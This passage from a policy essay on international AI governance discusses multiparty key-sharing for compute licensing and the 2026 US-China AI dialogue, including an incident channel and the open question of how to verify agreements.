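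Several parties could share the power to issue licences, much as in multiparty control. If every party has to sign, each has a veto, and anyone who destroys one of the sites where the signing keys are kept can also stop the supply of licences. A single veto would then stop chips that may belong to a compliant state, whereas in the Security Council a single veto protects the violator.

A rule that required three keys out of five, for example, would give no single party a veto, but it would also let three states shut down a fourth state's computing. A great power is unlikely to accept that for computing it considers vital to its defence, at least until it trusts the other key holders more than most rivals trust each other now.

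### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have begun official talks on AI. Their negotiators discussed it during trade consultations in September 2026, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges candid and constructive. Days later, President Trump and President Xi agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

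Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda on 10 November, a week before the two presidents were due to meet again in Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in control of the technology. The channel would let each government alert the other directly to a serious incident. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) mentions no inspections, limits on training or other verification in its account of his remarks. It adds that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to impose new guardrails.

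States have not yet agreed on limits to verify, so the lack of a verification mechanism is not surprising. The alert channel could still be useful. If a Chinese AI system accidentally broke into American hospital computers, a prompt explanation from Beijing might prevent retaliation. But Washington would have no agreed way to check that explanation and would have to compare it with its own intelligence.

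Exchanging testing methods could help prepare for verification, because two governments have to agree on what a test measures before either can rely on the other's results. Bessent presented the exchange only as a way to reduce shared risks and misunderstandings. Technical work on verification can begin before diplomats reach an agreement. Harack and colleagues point out that new methods of verifying missiles widened the options for arms control late in the Cold War and eventually helped make possible the 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles.
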